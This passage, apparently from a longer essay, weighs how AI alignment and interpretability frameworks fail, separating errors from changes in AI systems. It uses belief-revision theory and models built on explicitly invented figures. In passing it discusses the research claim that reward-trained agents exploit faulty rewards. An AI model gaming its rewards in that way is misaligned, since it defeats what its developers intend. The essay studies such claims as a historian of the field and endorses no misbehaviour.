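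Commenters made some good replies. One was that people who used drugs or surgery to become superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison with human growth is less favourable than it looks. Another was that training changes a model gradually, and motives it has already reinforced should mostly persist. A third was that developers could aim for trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability and leave the harder problem to them. These replies don't show that the Assistant's character would survive the change. The argument is about systems that don't yet exist, so evidence from present models can't confirm or refute it.

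### The tests and the stated condition

The old-system test is easier to run here than in most other cases, because every assistant starts as a base model and some base models are free to download. In the coin-flip experiment, the base model showed roughly the indifference that the simulators view predicts. Amram's results also support the claim that base models have learned many characters. The weaker reading of the view therefore passes the test, but the hash example remains a problem for the stronger reading.

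Janus defined a simulator by its training on prediction and left open how behaviour would diverge after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *preface to simulacra and simulators* likewise applies the concept to "purely self-supervised LLMs", meaning models that learn only by predicting data. Janus's 2022 claim therefore does not cover the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some readers extended the claim beyond such models. The Astral Codex Ten article, for example, treated ChatGPT as the same kind of system with its alien nature better hidden, which now looks too simple.

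Removing the chat format allows a limited version of the return test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no sign that it came from a user, it continued the request as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. But the coin flips show that some of the Assistant's preferences persist in text outside the Assistant's turns. The old behaviour returns only in part, so post-training has done more than select which character the model simulates.

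Researchers have therefore demoted the strict simulators view for AI assistants mainly because the systems changed. The persona selection model has not yet undergone such turnover, but the condition its authors set should make a future failure easier to classify. Suppose that in a few years researchers find agency that belongs to no character. If they find it only in heavily post-trained models, and the assistants of 2025 still fit the framework, then the framework will have failed because the systems changed. If they also find it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the framework was wrong about the systems it was written for. Because the condition dates from February 2026, nobody will have to reconstruct the framework's scope later.

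The condition is weak because it doesn't specify an amount of post-training. Defenders could blame any later failure on heavier training, even if the framework had been wrong all along. Phillips's exception for steep rises in import prices was better because he gave an example with a figure that readers could check. A comparable condition for language models might use the share of features that appear only after post-training. One study put this share at under 1%, and the framework's defenders could say what share would lead them to give it up. Somebody would also have to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 available after Anthropic retires it, so that outsiders could still run the test.

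## How each kind of turnover should change the catch-all probability

The three tests gave different answers for different cases, and often for different parts of one framework.

| Framework | Old-system test | Scope test | Return test | Cause of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders as a complete dictionary | Fails | Later language models were in scope | Does not apply | Error |
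| Phillips curve | Mostly passes | Phillips was cautious, but believers in a permanent menu were not | Mixed | Changed policy, plus an error about the menu |
| Findings about platforms and named models | Often impossible to run | Some papers claim too much | No case yet | Mostly changed systems |
| Safety theory for agents trained by reward | Passes on faulty rewards, doubtful on reward as a goal | Too wide on reward as a goal | Holds on faulty rewards, partly holds on reward as a goal | Both |
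| MIRI's argument about specifying values | Nearest examples pass | Disputed | No case yet | Both, and partly untested |
| Language models as simulators | Weaker reading passes | Limited to models trained only on prediction | Partly holds | Mostly changed systems |

Of the six cases, only the sparse autoencoders are a plain case of error. In most of the others, one part of the framework was wrong and another was right about systems that later changed or became rare. The six are not a random sample, so nobody could use them to estimate a failure rate for the field. It would also clearly be a mistake to count all six as errors and conclude that the next framework will probably be wrong too.

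### The present and the future catch-all

In physics the catch-all hypothesis needs no date, because the laws of motion don't change from one decade to the next. In AI the date matters, and two hypotheses need separate names:

- The present catch-all is that no framework stated so far fits the systems in use today.
- The future catch-all is that no framework stated so far will fit the systems in use at some later date, T.

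The stated frameworks may include one that fits current AI systems but none that fits later ones, or the reverse. In 2016, the theory of reward-trained agents fitted that year's game-playing programs in many respects, but it was a poor guide to the base models of 2021. In 2021, someone could reasonably have thought that no stated framework fitted GPT-3, although the list already included the old claim about faulty rewards, which would fit the agents of 2025.

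The list of stated frameworks is also tied to a date. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) credits Shimony with defining the catch-all as whatever lies outside the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed at a given time. By T, researchers will have proposed new frameworks, some of which may fit the systems of that time very well. The future catch-all therefore concerns how useful today's list will be at T, not how ignorant researchers will be then. This matters most to people who have to decide now, such as those writing safety rules that will apply for ten years.

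Turnover from error should raise the present catch-all probability, because researchers accepted a wrong account of systems they could examine. It should also raise the future catch-all probability, since people who misjudge today's systems will probably misjudge later ones. Turnover from changed systems should mainly raise the future catch-all probability. It is evidence that systems change enough to make good frameworks useless, but it is weak evidence about whether the old frameworks were good.

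### Revising beliefs and updating them

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in deciding how a database should absorb a new fact that conflicts with an old one. In *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) distinguished revising from updating. People revise their beliefs when they learn something new about a world that has stayed the same, and update them when the world has changed. In a later version of the paper, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) illustrate updating with a firm that raises Joe's salary by 5%. The old figure in the firm's records was right until the raise.

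The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you the book is there, you can conclude the magazine is not. If someone tells you instead that she has just put a book on the table, you can't conclude anything about the magazine, because it may have been there already.

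Katsuno and Mendelzon's method for updating changes each possible situation separately to fit the news, whereas revision discards the situations that conflict with the news. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) traces the updating method to an idea of Winslett's.

| Possible situation at first | After revision | After updating |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | Book only | Book only |
| Magazine only | Ruled out | Book and magazine |

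Suppose researchers in 2019 knew that one of two frameworks, A or B, was right about game-playing agents. An experiment on those agents that contradicted A would have left only B. An experiment on language models that contradicted A would have left both frameworks possible for game-playing agents, unless A's proponents had claimed that it covered language models too. Without that claim, the correct response to the language-model experiment was updating, and ruling out A for game-playing agents would have been revising.

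In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern call the contrast between a fixed and a changing world somewhat misleading. They argue that revision requires the truth of the sentences to stay fixed, rather than the world itself. "The block is on the table" can be true now and false in an hour, but the truth of "the block is on the table at time 0" can't change. Bayesian reasoning makes a similar assumption. They show that if every sentence is dated, updating is very nearly a kind of revision.

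The claim "The most capable AI systems get their abilities from reward" was reasonable in 2016, false in 2021 and partly true again by 2025. Without dates, the record looks as if AI researchers keep changing their minds, but dated claims about different years can all be correct. Both catch-alls have dates, so Bayes' theorem applies to each in the usual way.

Updating also has a weakness, which is that it can mistake an old error for a recent change. Friedman and Halpern describe a database in which Table 7 is in Office 1, until a new entry puts it in Office 2. Updating leads to the conclusion that somebody moved the table, even if the old entry was simply wrong. They show that the method in effect assumes unusual events happen as late as possible, so it always explains a surprise by a recent change. Researchers who are attached to a framework are tempted to explain its failure the same way.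 *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* points out that new evidence alone can't show whether the world has changed or the old belief was mistaken. Finding out requires evidence about the past, such as an old photograph of Office 1, and the old-system test in effect looks for evidence of this kind.

### Two rates

In a medical study of deaths from heart disease, some patients die of cancer first, so nobody learns when heart disease would have killed them. A competing-risks model gives each cause its own rate. It divides the number of deaths from that cause by the total years all patients were observed up to death from any cause.

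The same model works for frameworks, which researchers can drop for error or because the systems changed. All the figures in the following example are invented. A historian follows ten frameworks for a total of 40 framework-years, where one framework in use for one year counts as one. Researchers drop three of them for error and five because of changed systems, and two are still standing. The rates are

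λₑ = 3 / 40 = 0.075 a year for error

λ꜀ = 5 / 40 = 0.125 a year for changed systems

If the rates stay constant, the chance that a cause with rate λ strikes within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Over five years this gives:

| What happens to a framework within five years | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers drop it for error, if systems hold still | 1 − e^(−0.075 × 5) | 31% |
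| Researchers drop it because systems change, if nobody finds an error | 1 − e^(−0.125 × 5) | 46% |
| Researchers drop it for either reason | 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5) | 63% |

Researchers dropped eight frameworks out of ten, but treating that 80% as the chance of failure mixes the two causes and ignores how long the losses took. If the same eight losses had taken 400 framework-years, the figure would still be 80%, but the chance of losing a framework for either reason within five years would be about 10%.

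The 31% is relevant to the present catch-all because it excludes losses from changed systems. The chance that researchers will actually drop a framework for error within five years is lower, about 24%, because changed systems will end some frameworks before anyone finds their errors. Where systems change quickly, researchers may therefore record few errors even if their frameworks are no better than anyone else's.

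Three errors are also very little evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the five-year chance runs from 7% to 67%. The assumption of constant rates is doubtful too. Trišović found that researchers use newer language models for shorter periods, which suggests that the rate of turnover from changed systems may be rising, although individual models turn over faster than frameworks do.

### Detected errors and wrong frameworks

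The rate of detected error is only a proxy for how often frameworks are wrong. A field that tested nothing would detect no errors, even if many of its frameworks were wrong. The 31% is the chance that researchers find an error within five years and act on it, and some wrong frameworks last longer than that. Suppose researchers never reject a correct framework as wrong, and reject 60% of the wrong ones within five years. The chance that a framework is wrong is then 0.31 / 0.6, or about 52%. If they reject 80% of the wrong ones, it is about 39%.

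A wrong framework doesn't make the catch-all true either, because the right one may already be on the list. It was when economists trusted the Phillips curve as a menu, so that episode is evidence that economists can pick the wrong theory, but it gives little reason to think their list was incomplete. If one of the three errors in the invented example was of this kind, only two count toward the present catch-all, and the five-year figure falls from 31% to 22%.

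An error like the one about sparse autoencoders should raise the current catch-all probability the most, because researchers have lost the leading candidate and found no better one on the list.

### Frameworks that lapsed too early

The 31% estimate is fair only if changes of system are as likely to end a right framework as a wrong one. This is doubtful, because researchers who already have misgivings about a framework will probably give it up more readily when new systems arrive, and they can then give the change of systems as the reason. Some of the five frameworks that lapsed may therefore have contained errors that nobody had time to find.

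In the worst case, all five lapsed frameworks contained hidden errors. The rate of error is then 8 / 40 = 0.2 a year, and the five-year chance is 63%, the same as the figure for either cause, because both calculations count all eight losses. This is the upper bound for this kind of misclassification. Probably only some of the five contained hidden errors, and if three did, the chance is 53%. Each lapsed framework that passes the old-system test rules out one possible hidden error, which narrows the range.

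Early lapses also cut short the search for alternatives. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove under fairly weak assumptions that if scientists look hard for an alternative to a theory and find none, this should raise our probability that the theory is adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. A failed search is more likely if few alternatives exist, and if few exist, scientists are more likely to have found an adequate theory already. But the search may also have failed because the problem is hard.

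Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a good alternative exists and an independent 50% chance that the problem is hard. If an alternative exists, researchers have a 90% chance of finding it within ten years when the problem is easy and a 20% chance when it is hard.

| Years of search without success | Chance that an alternative exists | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
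| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 55% |
| 10 | 31% | 62% |

Ten years of failing to find an alternative theory is some evidence that none is missing, though it is also partly evidence that the problem is hard, and two years is very little evidence. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* suggests that the best evidence against missing theories would be long stability in a science, combined with vigorous attempts to find alternatives. In AI, a new kind of system often arrives before researchers have searched long enough for their failure to count for much.

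Changed systems can therefore keep the present catch-all high even when they are not evidence of poor judgement. Suppose that changes arrive at a rate of μ a year and that each one makes every stated framework useless. Suppose also that researchers facing a new kind of system find a framework that fits it at a rate of ν a year. In the long run, the field has no fitting framework for this share of the time:

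μ / (μ + ν)

If each event takes four years on average, the share is one half, even if nobody ever accepts a wrong framework. Someone who knows when the last change happened can make a better estimate than this average. At the same rate of discovery, the chance that nobody has yet found a fitting framework is 78% one year after a change and 37% after four years.

The catch-all probability can thus be high today because researchers keep accepting wrong frameworks or just because their frameworks are young. In the first case they need better methods, but in the second they may need only more time or more people.

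### One change, several frameworks

The model so far treats the ten frameworks as independent, but one change in AI systems can end several at once. The spread of language models reduced interest in reward-maximising agents, impact penalties and hand-written utility functions during the same few years. A historian who counts these three declines as separate evidence that AI systems change is counting one event three times.

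Suppose the 40 framework-years in the example covered eight calendar years, so an average of five frameworks were in use at a time. Suppose also that only two changes of systems occurred, and that each ended about half of the frameworks then in use. The rate for any one framework is still 0.125 a year, because changes of systems occur at 0.25 a year and each has a 50% chance of ending that framework. But the historian has observed two independent events instead of five, so she knows the rate much less precisely.

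If changes affected frameworks separately, the chance that five frameworks would all remain unaffected for five years would be about 4%. When one change affects many frameworks together, the chance is about 30%, mostly because there may be no change at all in that time. But a single change can then remove most of the list, which matters for the future catch-all because it is true only if every stated framework fails. Holding several frameworks therefore gives less protection than it seems to if they all depend on the same feature of present systems.

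Errors can have a shared cause too. If several frameworks rest on one misleading test, a better test may refute all of them in a month. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random autoencoders weaken every claim that relied on the standard scores. We should then count the separate misjudgements, which are usually fewer than the refuted claims.

### Claims about every capable agent

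The scope test can change how a case is classified. If the proponents of one of the five lapsed frameworks had claimed that it covered every capable agent, it would count as an error, making four errors and four losses to changed systems. The rate of error would rise to 0.1 a year, and the five-year chance of error to 39%.

It is usually fairer to classify each claim separately than to classify a whole framework at once. "Agents exploit faulty rewards" and "any powerful AI will be a reward-maximising agent" often appeared together, but only the broader claim was wrong about language models. Counting them as one framework would mean either overlooking the error in the broader claim or wrongly treating the narrower one as an error.

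A field can reduce its errors by narrowing the scope of its frameworks, without learning anything more about the systems that will matter later. If everyone limited their frameworks to the models of 2025, researchers would make fewer errors and the present catch-all might be low. But these frameworks would give little guidance once the models changed, so the future catch-all would be nearly as high as the probability of a change. Haavelmo's notion of autonomy is the better guide here, because the relations that help at T are those that hold in many possible kinds of system.

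### Kinds of system that nobody foresaw

One objection is that turnover from changed systems also comes from a failure to conceive of alternatives, so it should raise the catch-all probability as much as any error. Early language models already existed in 2016, and people in AI built the later ones. On this view, theorists who ignored such systems missed an important possibility, much as the scientists Stanford describes failed to think of a better theory.

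The reply is right that this was a failure, but it was a failure to imagine a kind of system, and no description of GPT-4 would have explained the game-playing agents of 2016 any better. The failure therefore belongs in the future catch-all, where we can include it by adding up over the kinds of system that might be in use at T:

P(future catch-all) = Σₛ P(s) × P(future catch-all | s)

Here s is a kind of system, and one of the kinds is "something nobody has foreseen". With invented figures:

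| Systems in use at T | Probability | Catch-all for that kind | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind as today's | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.210 |
| A different kind that people have foreseen | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| A kind that nobody has foreseen | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.42 |

In this example, the present catch-all is 0.3, the figure for systems like today's, and the future catch-all is 0.42. The figure for unforeseen systems is 0.9 rather than 1 because a framework sometimes holds for systems its authors did not foresee, as the claim about faulty rewards did. The weights suit a date in the near future. If changes came at 0.25 a year and T were five years away, the weight on systems like today's would be about 0.29. Dividing the rest equally between the other two kinds would raise the future catch-all to about 0.58.

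Suppose that discovering one more past error whose correction nobody had stated raises a historian's catch-all probability for today's kind of system from 0.3 to 0.4, and that discovering one more past change of systems moves 0.15 of the weight from today's kind to one of the others.

| Past turnover discovered | Present catch-all | Future catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| An error whose correction nobody had stated | 0.40 | 0.49 |
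| A change to a kind of system that people had foreseen | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A change to a kind of system that nobody had foreseen | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The sizes of these changes are assumptions, so the table can't show that surprises matter more than errors for the future catch-all. If errors had a larger effect, or also raised the catch-alls for other kinds of system, they would matter more than surprises. Which catch-alls rise depends much less on the figures. An error raises both, while a change of systems raises the future one and leaves the present one roughly unchanged, apart from the effect of having young frameworks.

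The objection still has some force, because the lack of imagination that may have kept researchers from foreseeing language models may also be keeping them from theories of the systems they have. If so, the present catch-all probability should rise a little. But foreseeing new systems is harder than explaining existing ones, because researchers can't run experiments on a system nobody has built. Experiments on an existing system may lead them to a theory they had missed.

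More basically, the 0.42 requires a probability for unforeseen systems and another for the catch-all if such systems arrive. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, argues that nobody should give a catch-all a numerical prior or likelihood. He also rejects the arguments for always including a catch-all. Someone who takes this advice can leave out unforeseen systems and say that the future catch-all probability is about one third if the systems at T are of a kind people have foreseen. That claim is safer, but the history of AI gives good reason to doubt that the systems will be of a foreseen kind.

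A range may be the best compromise. If the weight on unforeseen systems is between 0.05 and 0.40, and the catch-all for them is between 0.5 and 1, the total runs from 0.34 to 0.61. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* similarly argues that people may reasonably be more or less optimistic about the ordinary catch-all when the evidence does not settle the matter. Every value in the range is above 0.3, so the future catch-all exceeds the present one as long as today's frameworks fit new kinds of system less well than current ones.

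The division into kinds may also be too sharp. The same paper describes how a dispute over whether modern humans evolved only in Africa or in several regions became a comparison of many theories that propose different amounts of interbreeding. LLM agents are a similar mixture, combining training on text with training by reward. A list with separate entries for "language models" and "reward-trained agents" would have missed the combination. Perhaps some of the probability assigned to unforeseen systems should go to mixtures of familiar ones, for which today's frameworks may be partly right.

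### When a framework returns

When the systems a dropped framework described partly come back, researchers sometimes return to that framework. It was already on the list, so returning to it, unlike adding a new theory, takes no probability out of the catch-all. Any change in the catch-all probability has to come from the evidence.

Suppose a neglected framework has a 5% probability of being right about today's systems, the other stated frameworks share 65%, and the present catch-all has 30%. Researchers observe behaviour that was 90% likely under the neglected framework and, on average, 30% likely under the other stated ones. If the behaviour was also 30% likely under the unstated frameworks, the neglected framework rises to 14% and the catch-all falls to 27%. If it was 50% likely under the unstated frameworks, the catch-all rises to 38%. A neglected framework's success therefore lowers the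 present catch-all only if the evidence was less likely under the unstated frameworks than under the stated ones taken together, and nobody can check that directly. The success is stronger evidence that the old framework deserves more attention than it is that the list of frameworks is complete.

A return's effect on the future catch-all is easier to defend, because a return is one of the few direct signs that a framework can outlast the systems it was made for. In the sum above, a return might lower the catch-all from 0.5 to 0.3 for foreseen kinds of system and from 0.9 to 0.8 for unforeseen kinds, which would reduce the total from 0.42 to about 0.38. The claim about faulty rewards justifies some reduction, since it held for networks that had first learned from human text. The claim that trained agents have reward as their goal justifies a smaller one, because it partly came true for a reason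 its proponents had not given.

A single case of a lapsed framework becoming useful again should not count for too much. People notice when an old idea works again and seldom list the ideas that stayed useless, so the known cases overstate how often this happens. A fairer test would be to write down which lapsed frameworks should work again, and under what conditions, before anyone builds the systems.

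Researchers can benefit from an old framework's return only if they have kept it on the list. A framework they had removed would have to come back through the catch-all, as if nobody had ever thought of it. It is better to keep the framework, with a date and a description of the systems it fitted, and lower only the probability that it fits today's systems.
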